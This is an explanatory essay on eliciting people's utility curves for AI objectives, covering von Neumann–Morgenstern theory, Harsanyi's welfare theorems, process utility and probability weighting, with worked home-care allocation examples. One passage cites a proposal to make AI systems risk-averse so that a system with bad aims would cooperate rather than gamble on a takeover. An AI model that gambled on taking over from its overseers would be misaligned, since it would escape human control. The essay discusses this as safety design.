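# Eliciting Human Utility Curves for AI Objectives: Separating Attitudes to Risk from Judgments of Value

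## What a utility curve is and why an AI's objective needs one

A utility curve assigns a number to every amount of some good, such as money, hours of care or years of life, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Decision theorists usually infer the curve from the person's choices between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes depend on stated chances, such as a coin flip for $100 or an operation that succeeds nine times in ten. If a designer makes this curve the objective of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the curve determines both how much risk the system takes on somebody's behalf and how much an extra unit of the good is worth. The worth of an extra unit matters when the system has to choose who receives it.

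*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) illustrates the usual shape of a utility curve with bread. More bread always brings more utility, but each piece adds less than the last, and a person with no bread gains enormously from the first piece. The curve therefore keeps rising but gets flatter. Utility curvature is how much the curve bends.

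### From lotteries to numbers

A ranking of outcomes reveals very little about the shape of a utility curve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit that ranking, but so do 100, 2 and 1. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed using a lottery between the best and worst options to find where the middle one lies. In this example, the questioner offers a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and varies the chance of Cardiff until the person finds the lottery exactly as good as Bangkok for sure. This kind of question is called a standard gamble. If the person is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, and Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 0.75.

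That last step assumes that people value a lottery at its expected utility, the average of the utilities of its outcomes with each one weighted by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Von Neumann and Morgenstern (vNM) replaced the assumption with four conditions on preferences.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
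- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a chance p of B with C otherwise is at least as good as the same chance of A with C otherwise.

They proved that a person meets all four conditions if and only if some function u exists whose expected value ranks lotteries as that person ranks them. The proof also shows how to build u. Continuity guarantees that for every outcome there is a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the person considers equally good. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. Independence allows each prize in a lottery to be replaced with its matching gamble. Multiplying out the chances then reduces the lottery to a single chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise. That chance equals the lottery's expected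 utility, and a consistent chooser prefers the lottery where it is larger.

The theorem does not fix the zero point or the unit of the utility scale. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok must get 4, because 4 is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this freedom to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The claim that Bangkok has four times the utility of Amsterdam is meaningless, since it holds on one scale and fails on another. Ratios of differences are the same on every scale, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is always three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. Because the zero point and unit are arbitrary, the numbers also can't be compared between people. Two people can give identical answers to every lottery question even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the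 other merely dislikes it least. Adding up utilities across people therefore requires a further assumption about how their scales correspond.

Even when vNM utility describes only one person, philosophers disagree about whether u measures anything in the mind, such as strength of desire, or is only a convenient summary of choices. The theorem is compatible with both views. The theorem's conditions are also demanding. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes the best-known violation, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Most people prefer $1 million for sure to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. For someone maximising expected utility, the first preference implies that 0.11 × u($1m)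 is greater than 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility curve fits both choices.

### Certainty equivalents and the power form

A curve that flattens as it rises is concave. *Neilson's Weak vs. Strong Loss Aversion* (2026) gives the two standard readings of concavity, that extra amounts add less and less utility and that the person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. For someone who maximises expected utility, the two go together by Jensen's inequality, which implies that on a concave curve the average utility of several different amounts is lower than the utility of their average. A straight line describes a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average amount. A convex curve, which steepens as it rises, describes a risk seeker.

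A lottery's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the lottery. The risk premium, in its simplest form, is the lottery's average payoff minus its certainty equivalent, which is the amount the person would give up on average to be rid of the risk. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured both in language models by offering them a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and sure amounts between 5 and 15 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57 tokens, and so a risk premium of about 2.4, while the later GPT-5.1 had a certainty equivalent of 9.29.

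To get from a few answers to a whole curve, analysts pick a formula. The power form is

u(x) = x^a

where x is the amount and a is a single number to estimate. The curve is concave when a lies between 0 and 1, straight when a is 1, and convex when a is above 1. Under this form a chance p of winning X, with nothing otherwise, has a certainty equivalent of X × p^(1/a), so doubling the prize doubles the certainty equivalent.

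An alternative is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), u(x) = −e^(−αx), where a larger α means more caution. Under CARA, a person's existing wealth doesn't affect which gambles they accept. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used CARA in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* to train language models to be cautious with money, setting α at 0.01 per dollar. An agent with that curve values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, so it would choose the gamble over a sure $37 but not over a sure $39.

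### One respondent's answer

Suppose a respondent faces lotteries over 0 to 100 hours of home care. The respondent judges 36 hours for sure to be exactly as good as an even chance of 100 hours or none. The lottery's average payoff is 50 hours, so the risk premium is 14 hours.

In the textbook reading, u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. The lottery then has an expected utility of 0.5, and since 36 hours are just as good, u(36) = 0.5. The power form, rescaled so that u(100) = 1, gives 0.36^a = 0.5, so a = ln 0.5 / ln 0.36, or about 0.68.

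That answer makes the first 36 hours worth as much as the other 64 together. The values of smaller blocks also depend on the formula. Under the power form, the first 10 hours are worth about 0.21 on the scale, about three times the 0.07 for the last 10. A CARA curve with α at about 0.0118 per hour passes through the same three points but puts the first 10 hours at 0.16. An even chance of 50 hours or none is worth 18 guaranteed hours under the power form and about 21 under CARA, so a second question could decide between the two formulas.

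More questions of the same kind would not so easily reveal why the curve bends. Extra hours may matter less to the respondent as they accumulate, because the first ones go on meals and medicines and the later ones on tidying. The respondent may value every hour equally but have an intrinsic risk attitude, a dislike of risk in value itself, and so accept a lower average in exchange for a decent minimum. Probability weighting could also produce the same answer, if a respondent with a perfectly straight curve treats a 50% chance as if it were 36%. So could fear of loss, if the respondent thinks of the sure 36 hours as already in hand and of a zero as losing them. Finally, the respondent may dislike gambling as such, particularly with something as serious as care, which the economist John Harsanyi called process utility. Any combination of these could be at work.

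The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rivals to expected utility gives a smaller example of this. One coffee drinker loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. Another enjoys the second cup as much as the first, but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a very valuable upside. Both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two. Under expected utility theory, both must have a concave utility curve, although only the first drinker gets less from the second cup than from the first.

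Evidence also suggests that the diminishing value of money cannot fully explain people's caution. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin considered someone who maximises expected utility and who, at any level of wealth, would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If diminishing value alone explains the refusal, the value of an additional dollar must fall by more than an eleventh over every $210 of wealth. This limits how much utility any prize can add, and Rabin proved that the same person must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Refusing the small bet seems ordinary, but refusing the large one whatever the prize seems absurd, so something besides the diminishing value of money is probably behind many small refusals.

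Defenders of expected utility reply that the outcomes need fuller descriptions. Someone who turns down a sure 36 hours of care and ends up with none also feels regret, which makes the outcome worse than simply having no care. Once the description includes regret, preferences like Allais's become consistent again. This may well save the theory of choice, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to reuse the numbers, because the utility at the bottom of the curve is then the utility of no care *and regret*. The curve does not give a utility for receiving no care without having gambled.

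### What the bend does in an AI's objective

Leaving curvature out of an objective is itself a decision about risk. Koenig (2012) notes in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* that a planner that maximises expected total reward has a linear utility function. For a respondent who would accept a sure 36 hours of home care instead of the coin flip, such a planner would turn down even a sure 49 hours and take the flip. Current language models also lean towards risk neutrality. Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models are generally closer to risk-neutral than older ones, and that many seem to treat the amount of a good as if it were its utility. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was an exception because it was more cautious and varied more between domains.

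An assistant that acts for one person may need only to copy that person's choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent given only the choices correctly predicted an average of 74% of each person's later decisions, against 71% for an agent given only the instructions. These predictions did not require anyone to establish why a person was cautious.

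The same is true of the training by Dhoot and colleagues. They follow a proposal in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* that AI companies make their systems risk-averse in resources, so that a system with bad aims would cooperate rather than gamble on a takeover. In their written character description, the model calls itself risk-averse and explains that "money, compute, and other assets have steeply diminishing marginal utility for me". This treats two of the respondent's possible motives as one, which matters little when the only concern is which gamble the system declines.

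Even with one user, though, a system with the wrong model of caution can misjudge what that user values. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have a one-half chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant and are certain of one at the mediocre restaurant. Nate takes the chance, and Kate chooses the mediocre restaurant. If going without dinner has a value of zero, an assistant that assumed Kate maximizes expected utility would wrongly conclude that she values the mediocre dinner at least half as much as the fashionable one.

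Most methods for learning a reward function from people's preferences assume that people maximize expected utility, according to *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The paper's preliminary experiments on robots moving among people used preferences from risk-sensitive users. Learners that allowed for loss aversion and the overweighting of rare events recovered reward functions that led to substantially better decisions than those recovered by learners that assumed expected utility.

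The shape of the curve matters more when the system divides a good between several people. If it adds up everyone's utility and each person's curve is concave, an hour does more good for someone who has few hours than for someone who has many, so the system will accept a smaller total in order to share more evenly. How much it gives up depends on how sharply the curves bend. *Distribution Aggregation via Continuous Thiele's Rules* (2024) takes relative risk aversion, a measure of curvature from the theory of risky choice, and renames it inequality aversion for a planner who uses the function to balance fairness against total welfare. The mathematics is the same for risk and inequality, but people's attitudes to the two may differ. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), 73% of participants were more averse to inequality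 in society than to risk in their own lives.

The answer of 36 is a reason to spread hours of care widely if the respondent gave it because later hours do less good, but not if they misjudged a 50% chance or hate gambling. A system that takes a = 0.68 from the answer and uses it to share out care will behave the same way in all three cases.

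## Harsanyi on gambling choices and impersonal welfare judgments

Before using the answer of 36 hours to share out care, a designer has to decide whether the utility curve should represent how the respondent chooses between gambles or how much good the hours do. From 1953 onwards, John Harsanyi argued that a curve based on choices between gambles can also be used to measure good. The objections to his argument help identify when it can't be used that way.

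### The 1953 paper

By the early 1950s, most branches of economics used only ordinal utility, which ranks outcomes by a person's preferences. Two fields still used cardinal utility, which also measures how large the differences between outcomes are. Welfare economists used it to judge how a society should distribute income, and decision theorists used it to explain choices between lotteries. In *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking*, Harsanyi (1953) opposed the view that these two uses were unrelated and that a utility curve taken from gambling choices was therefore irrelevant to welfare.

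Harsanyi began with judgments about income distributions. When a poor person recommends a distribution that heavily favours the poor, nobody else can tell whether they are setting their own interests aside, as Mongin and Pivato point out in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. Harsanyi held that judgments about social welfare are "nonegoistic impersonal judgments of preference", a phrase Mongin (2001) quotes in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*. A preference is impersonal if the person chooses a distribution in "complete ignorance" of their own place in it and of the places of the people they love. Harsanyi equated this ignorance with having exactly the same chance of occupying each position, from first to last. Someone who chooses on those terms is choosing between lotteries, so the theory of lotteries also applies to welfare judgments.

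Harsanyi held that cardinal utility rests on the same principle in gambling choices and welfare judgments. He thought the numbers may differ because gamblers are irrational and because chances in the "social game" are unequal. The first reason implies that a curve drawn from real bets may contain mistakes that nobody would want in a welfare judgment. The second presumably means that real people don't have an equal chance of every income. For example, someone from a rich family who votes on a tax reform already has a good idea of where they will end up.

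On this account, the right curve for sharing out care is the one the respondent would use if they were equally likely to be any of the people who need it. The respondent's answer of 36 is evidence about that curve, but it was about their own hours, and they may have made mistakes.

### The impartial observer, step by step

Economists call Harsanyi's argument the impartial observer theorem. The economist William Vickrey had sketched a similar argument in a single paragraph in 1945.

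Suppose a society consists of Ann and Bob, and an observer compares two ways of distributing income. Under the first, each receives $40,000. Under the second, one receives $81,000 and the other $9,000, so the total is $10,000 larger. The observer imagines having an equal chance of being either person. The first distribution then gives her $40,000 for sure, and the second gives her an even chance of $81,000 or $9,000.

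The next step is to apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to her choice. If her utility is the square root of income in thousands of dollars, the equal distribution is worth about 6.3. The unequal one is worth the average of 9 and 3, which is 6. She therefore chooses equality despite the smaller total, and would do so for any equal income above $36,000. The last step is to treat her choice as a moral ranking of the two distributions. For a society of n people, the ranking follows the average of their utilities:

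W(x) = (1/n) × [u(x₁) + u(x₂) + … + u(xₙ)]

As long as the number of people stays the same, this formula ranks distributions in the same order as the utilitarian sum of utilities.

Mongin separates the assumptions in this argument because a critic can reject one and keep the others. Someone might agree that impartial people should ignore their own position but deny that they should treat every position as equally likely. The philosopher John Rawls went further in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and rejected probabilities altogether. He held that people who knew nothing about their own position would choose the arrangement in which the worst-off do best, a rule known as maximin. Maximin favours $10,000 each over the distribution with $81,000 and $9,000, although one person then gets $71,000 less and the other gets $1,000 more. Harsanyi's *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*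 (1975) replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Mongin considers a position between the two, in which observers use probabilities they choose themselves, though different observers may then reach different rankings.

The example above also gives Ann and Bob the same utility curve, as Vickrey's version requires. Mongin finds this requirement hard to accept because people's attitudes to risk differ. He also doubts that an observer who judges every position by her own tastes is being impartial. In a footnote to *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955), Harsanyi required the observer to judge each position by the tastes of the person who holds it. To imagine being Ann with an income of $9,000, the observer must imagine having Ann's tastes as well as that income.

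This change can alter the result. Suppose Ann's utility is still the square root of her income in thousands of dollars, but Bob's is one tenth of his income in thousands. Both scales run from 0 for no income to 10 for $100,000.

| Distribution | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 each | 6.3 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| $81,000 for Ann, $9,000 for Bob | 9.0 | 0.9 | 4.95 |
| $9,000 for Ann, $81,000 for Bob | 3.0 | 8.1 | 5.55 |

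The observer now prefers to give most of the money to Bob, because his curve does not flatten. This ranking also depends on the scales. Halving all of Bob's utilities would leave his choices between lotteries unchanged, but the best distribution would then give Ann $81,000.

The theorem therefore requires more than each person's answers to lottery questions. In Mongin and Pivato's formal statement, Ann, Bob and the observer all have preferences that satisfy the vNM conditions, but each prize in the observer's lotteries combines a person's situation with that person's preferences. When only Ann's situation is at stake, the observer must rank the options as Ann does. But Ann's and Bob's answers cannot determine how the observer ranks being Ann on $9,000 against being Bob on $81,000, so the observer's own comparisons determine how Ann's and Bob's utility scales compare.

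Harsanyi believed that we can compare different people's utilities, although imperfectly. His encyclopedia entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) supposes a single function V that gives anyone's utility from their resources and psychological characteristics. V is the same for everybody because the characteristics account for the differences between people. He conceded that we know very little about V and will make significant errors, especially about people from very different backgrounds.

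The observer's own attitude to risk is also a problem. Mongin and Pivato credit Prasanta Pattanaik with noticing in 1968 that the vNM conditions give the observer a particular risk attitude. This attitude is subjective, so an observer with a different one could reach a different ranking. Grant, Kajii and colleagues distinguish lotteries over whose identity the observer will have from lotteries over what will happen in society. They show that an observer who must be indifferent between the two kinds arrives at Harsanyi's utilitarianism. She also has to ignore fairness and the differences between people's attitudes to risk.

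### The aggregation theorem

The 1955 article contains a second argument, the social aggregation theorem, which does not involve an imagined observer. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) presents it with three premises, in terms of what is good for each person and what is good overall.

- Each person's ranking of prospects, or lotteries, satisfies the vNM conditions.
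- The moral ranking of prospects satisfies them too.
- Ex ante Pareto: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The conclusion is that the moral ranking follows a weighted sum of individual utilities. For two people,

W = w₁ × U(Ann) + w₂ × U(Bob)

where w₁ and w₂ are positive numbers.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove this with pieces of fruit, but the proof also works with incomes. If the first of two coins lands heads, Ann and Bob each receive $40,000, and if it lands tails, neither receives anything. If the second lands heads, only Ann receives $40,000, and if it lands tails, only Bob does. The coins are equally good for Ann, because each gives her an even chance of $40,000 or nothing. The same is true for Bob, so by ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall.

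Because the moral ranking satisfies the vNM conditions, the value of each coin is the average of the values of its two results. If we set the moral value of both people having nothing at zero, the value of both having $40,000 must equal the value of only Ann having it plus the value of only Bob having it. If Bob gets nothing in every outcome, ex ante Pareto makes the moral ranking follow Ann's own ranking of lotteries, so the moral value of her share is her utility multiplied by some constant. The same reasoning applies to Bob, and adding the two values gives the weighted sum.

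An egalitarian may object that the coins are not equally good, because Ann and Bob always end up equal with the first coin and never with the second. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers who reject ex ante Pareto for uncertain prospects but keep it for certain outcomes.

The aggregation theorem requires less of individual utilities than the impartial observer theorem does. Each person's utility can be on any vNM scale, and nobody has to compare Ann's utility with Bob's, because a change in Ann's scale can be offset by a change in her weight. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and Harsanyi acknowledged in a note that value judgments could still influence them unless people's utilities could be compared objectively. In the impartial observer argument, equal weights come from the observer's equal chance of being each person. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*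 points out that Harsanyi thought no extra premise about equality was necessary.

A developer who adds up several people's utility curves must choose how much weight to give each one. Scaling every curve from 0 to 1, for example, assumes that moving from the worst outcome to the best matters equally for everyone.

### The objection of Arrow and Rawls

Both theorems yield a sum of vNM utilities, whereas classical utilitarians wanted to add up well-being. The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), and Rawls, in 1971, objected to treating vNM utility as well-being. In Harsanyi's summary of their objection, vNM utilities have no place in ethics because they merely express people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the philosopher John Broome calls doubts about the link between these utilities and well-being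 "the standard objection" to Harsanyi's case for utilitarianism. Amartya Sen and John Weymark later developed the objection into a detailed critique.

In the example of Ann and Bob, the observer gave Bob $81,000 because Bob's utility rises in a straight line with income. That may be a good reason if later dollars do him as much good as earlier ones. But if money benefits him exactly as much as it benefits Ann and he simply minds risk less, the observer has taken income from Ann because Bob is more willing to gamble.

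A square-root curve fits someone whose well-being is the square root of income, but it also fits someone whose well-being rises in a straight line with income and who is cautious about risks to well-being itself. As with the two coffee drinkers, choices between lotteries cannot distinguish these two people, and both can satisfy all four vNM conditions. Mongin discusses the more general complaint that nothing in a person's preferences singles out the vNM numbers as the right ones for social ethics.

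### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi replied that vNM utilities do measure how much outcomes matter to people, provided that they are interpreted correctly. Part of his case is that differences in utility have a clear meaning in terms of choice. His encyclopedia entry compares a move from A to A′ with a move from B to B′. The utilities satisfy

U(A′) − U(A) > U(B′) − U(B)

exactly when the person prefers an even chance of A′ or B to an even chance of B′ or A. Moving the negative terms to the other side and halving everything turns the comparison of differences into a comparison of two lotteries.

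Applied to home care, this method can test whether going from 10 hours to 40 matters more to the respondent than going from 50 to 90. The interviewer offers a choice between an even chance of 40 or 50 hours and an even chance of 10 or 90. If the respondent prefers the first lottery, the step from 10 to 40 makes the larger difference in utility. Both options are coin flips, so a general like or dislike of gambling gives no reason to choose one over the other.

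Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, argued that people had often misinterpreted these curves. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had made clear that their theory disregards process utility, such as the excitement of watching a roulette wheel or the anxiety of waiting for the result of a gamble. Harsanyi contrasted process utility with outcome utility, the value of what the person ends up with.

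*A Process Approach to the Utility for Gambling* (Le Menestrel, 2001) quotes an example from the economist Jacob Marschak that helps explain why expected utility theory leaves out process utility. A mountain climber who has no wish to die prefers a 95% chance of survival to both an 80% chance and a 100% chance. No utilities for living and dying fit these preferences, because preferring 95% to 80% implies that living has the higher utility, which would make 100% the best option. The climber wants to live and also enjoys the danger, but the theory covers only the wish to live. Le Menestrel reports that Harsanyi returned to the subject in 1993 and argued that the theory concerns only "outcome-oriented attitudes". Harsanyi held that process utility had to be excluded for the utility function to be cardinal.

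Setting process utility aside, Harsanyi saw a person's willingness to take risks for something as a sign of how much it matters to them. A patient who accepts a considerable risk of dying in an operation that might let them walk again presumably cares a great deal about walking. On this view, Bob takes even bets on income because later dollars matter as much to him as earlier ones. His risk attitude has moral significance because it follows from what he cares about.

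This is a good answer to the claim that vNM utilities express *merely* an attitude to gambling, since people take larger risks for things that matter more to them. But it doesn't account for every kind of caution. A respondent might prefer an even chance of 40 or 50 hours to an even chance of 10 or 90 because they refuse to risk ending up with only 10. They may still think that going from 50 to 90 would do them more good than going from 10 to 40. This intrinsic risk attitude concerns outcomes, so excluding process utility does not remove it.

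### Process utility in a respondent's answers

Even within its limits, the reply applies only to what the theory covers, and a respondent's answers may also reflect other things. Someone who hates gambling will still hate it when an interviewer asks about hours of care. Harsanyi recognized this kind of problem in 1955, noting that actual preferences may violate the theory's conditions because of, for example, a certain "love of danger". In that case, he suggested using the preferences the person would have with perfect information, logic and care. This protects the theory, but an interviewer can't observe those preferences.

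Attitudes to gambling are particularly likely to distort answers to the question about 36 hours. In Harsanyi's terms, the question compares the step from 0 to 36 hours with the step from 36 to 100. One lottery then gives an even chance of 100 hours or none, while the other gives 36 hours either way, so any dislike of gambling counts against only the first.

*The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* (Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker, 2004) provides a model that shows the effect on the curve. In it, people value lotteries by averaging a utility function u over the possible outcomes, as in the standard theory, but value sure outcomes by a different function v. Suppose the respondent's u is a straight line from 0 for no hours to 1 for 100 hours. The coin flip is then worth 0.5, and 36 hours would be worth 0.36 as part of a lottery. The respondent can still find the coin flip and a sure 36 hours equally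 good if certainty adds 0.14, the equivalent of 14 hours. An analyst who ignores this bonus will conclude that u(36) is 0.5 and report a concave curve, even though the respondent values every hour equally.

A second question without the sure option can reveal the mistake. The interviewer offers a choice between an even chance of 30 or 50 hours and the original even chance of 100 or none. A respondent whose utility follows the power curve with a = 0.68 will prefer the first lottery, because its utility is about 0.53 and the second's is 0.5. The respondent with the straight line will prefer the second, because its average is 50 hours and the first's is only 40. Le Menestrel also recommends comparing only risky options, to avoid bias from process utility. However, this method can misclassify someone who treats a 50% chance of the better result as if it were 36%. That person will value the first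 lottery at about 37 hours and the second at 36, and so will answer like the person with the concave curve even though their own curve is straight.

Le Menestrel uses the same idea to reinterpret the Allais paradox. When people choose between small chances of 5 million and 1 million, both options are gambles, so the choice shows which outcomes and probabilities they prefer. Le Menestrel concludes that people who favour the 5 million there but keep a sure million when offered one must dislike gambling itself. This explanation preserves expected utility for outcomes. It can also be tested, because someone who keeps a sure million for this reason must also keep any larger sure sum. But choices won't reveal a dislike of gambling that is too weak to reverse them.

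Le Menestrel argues that expected utility theory can't handle the process utility of gambling by including it in the description of each outcome, as defenders of the theory do with regret. The theory has to assign a utility to every outcome on its own, with a probability of 1, but someone who is certain to receive a million has not gambled for it.

Diecidue and colleagues show that a taste or distaste for gambling almost unavoidably leads people to violate basic principles of rationality. One of these is stochastic dominance, which requires people to prefer a lottery that improves their chances of better outcomes. If the straight-line respondent always values certainty at 14 extra hours, 50 hours for sure will seem like 64, so they will turn down an even chance of 55 or 60 hours, even though both are better than 50. Most respondents would presumably notice such an obvious mistake, which suggests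 that the bonus for certainty varies with the question. That would make it harder to correct for, because an analyst could not simply subtract 14 hours from every answer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had written that a specific utility of gambling "cannot be formulated free of contradiction on this level", and Diecidue and colleagues suggest that the two men may have foreseen this problem.

There is also evidence that risk can change how people rank health outcomes. Diecidue and colleagues describe a study by Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto in which participants preferred death to severe impairment after a stroke. When each outcome had only a 25% chance of happening, with full recovery otherwise, they preferred the risk of impairment to the risk of death. This is a more serious problem than a bonus for certainty, because a designer would get opposite answers about which outcome is worse,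 depending on whether the question presented the outcomes as certain or as risks.

Process utility can also affect the impersonal judgment that Harsanyi wanted. Equal incomes are the only distribution that involves no gamble for his observer. Suppose she values every dollar equally but dislikes gambling. The unequal distribution of $81,000 and $9,000 gives her $45,000 on average, so she will choose $40,000 each if avoiding the gamble is worth more than $5,000 to her. Her dislike of gambling then looks like a concern for equality. The same could happen in experiments that ask people to choose behind a veil of ignorance. Researchers could check for it by replacing the equal distribution with one that gives $50,000 to one person and $30,000 to the other. An observer with the square-root curve would still prefer this to $81,000 and $9,000, but one who had only been avoiding the gamble would switch.

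## Asking lottery questions and correcting for distorted probabilities

Harsanyi wanted to use the preferences people would have with perfect information, logic and care, but an interviewer has only the answers people actually give. Those answers depend on the kind of question the interviewer asks. The curve an analyst draws from them also depends on whether the respondent gives a 50% chance a weight of 50%.

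### Certainty equivalents

The answer of 36 hours came from a question used in the certainty-equivalent method. In a common version, every lottery is a coin flip. After hearing 36, the interviewer asks which sure amount is as good as an even chance of 36 or none, and then which is as good as an even chance of 36 or 100. If the respondent maximises expected utility, these answers have utilities of 0.25 and 0.75. Under the power curve with exponent 0.68, they would be about 13 and 65 hours. The interviewer can check them by offering an even chance of 13 or 65 hours, which should again be worth 36.

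People find it fairly easy to compare one lottery with one sure amount, and each answer gives a point on the curve. However, later questions reuse earlier answers, so a mistake about the 36 hours also shifts the other two points. Using a 25% and a 75% chance of 100 hours instead would avoid this, but would add two more probabilities that the respondent might misjudge. Some people also answer by calculating the average payoff. *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) reported two experiments in which 20 participants gave average payoffs as their certainty equivalents. Their curves look perfectly straight, but this may only reflect the calculation, not how they value the payoffs.

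### Correcting for probability weighting

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made probability weighting part of prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose under risk. The simplest model multiplies each outcome's utility by a weight that depends only on that outcome's probability. This leads to absurd choices. If a 50% chance has a weight of 0.42, the two weights in a coin flip add to only 0.84. Someone with a straight utility curve would then value an even chance of 60 or 61 hours at about 51 hours, and would prefer a sure 55 hours even though the gamble guarantees at least 60.

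The economist John Quiggin solved this problem in 1982 with rank-dependent utility, and Tversky and Kahneman used the same idea in their 1992 version of prospect theory. For a chance p of a better outcome x, with a worse outcome y otherwise, the value of the lottery is

V = w(p) × u(x) + [1 − w(p)] × u(y)

The function w turns the probability of the better outcome into a weight, and the worse outcome gets the rest, so the weights add up to 1. With more than two outcomes, the analyst ranks them from best to worst. Each outcome's weight is then how much w rises when the analyst adds its probability to the total probability of all the better outcomes.

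Tversky and Kahneman's formula for w has a single parameter, γ:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Drichoutis and Lusk (2012) put typical estimates between 0.56 and 0.71 in *What Can Multiple Price Lists Really Tell Us about Risk Preferences?* Values in this range give small chances too much weight and large chances too little. At Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 0.61, a 10% chance has a weight of about 0.19, a 50% chance 0.42, and a 90% chance 0.71.

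To correct the respondent's answer, the analyst replaces the probability with its weight. With u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, an even chance of 100 hours or none is worth w(0.5), so

u(36) = w(0.5) = 0.42

instead of 0.50. The exponent of the power curve becomes ln 0.42 / ln 0.36, or about 0.85, up from 0.68.

On a straight curve, 36 hours would have a utility of 0.36, so the correction removes more than half of the apparent bend. This matters when a system allocates care. If everyone has the same curve, an extra hour is worth about 1.7 times as much to someone with 10 hours as to someone with 50 on the uncorrected curve, but only about 1.3 times as much on the corrected one. A system using the corrected curve would therefore give up fewer total hours of care to make the distribution more even.

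The result depends on γ, which is estimated from other people's choices. A γ of 0.56 would give the respondent an exponent of 0.91, and a γ of 0.71 would give 0.76. An interviewer can reduce this problem by choosing a probability that needs little correction. As Wakker and Deneffe note, people on average treat a chance of one third as about one third, although a particular respondent may not. The correction also assumes that weighting probabilities is a mistake, but some philosophers consider it a rational attitude to risk.

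### Follow-up questions

A second certainty equivalent can show whether the correction is appropriate. Suppose the interviewer offers a 90% chance of 100 hours and otherwise none. If the respondent's curve bends as much as the first answer suggests and they treat probabilities correctly, their certainty equivalent is 100 × 0.9^(1/0.68), or about 86 hours. If they have the milder curve and give the 90% chance a weight of 0.71, it is 100 × 0.71^(1/0.85), or about 67 hours.

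The contrast is even clearer for a 10% chance of 100 hours, which is worth about 3 hours with curvature alone. With the milder curve and weighting, it is worth about 14 hours, more than the lottery's average of 10. Under the second account, the same respondent would seem cautious about a coin flip and eager to gamble on a long shot.

The table gives two other explanations for the answer of 36, both of which assume the respondent has a straight utility curve. In the first, they distort probabilities more strongly, with γ at about 0.51. In the second, they treat certainty as worth 14 extra hours, as in the model of Diecidue and colleagues.

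| Explanation for the answer of 36 | Sure amount equal to a 90% chance of 100 hours | Sure amount equal to a 10% chance of 100 hours | Chance of 100 hours that equals an even chance of 36 or 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature alone | 86 | 3 | 75% |
| Milder curvature and weighting | 67 | 14 | 86% |
| Straight curve and stronger weighting | 60 | 20 | 89% |
| Straight curve and a bonus for certainty | 76 | None | 68% |

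The third column has no answer for the certainty bonus because the respondent would prefer a guarantee of no hours to a free 10% chance of 100 hours.

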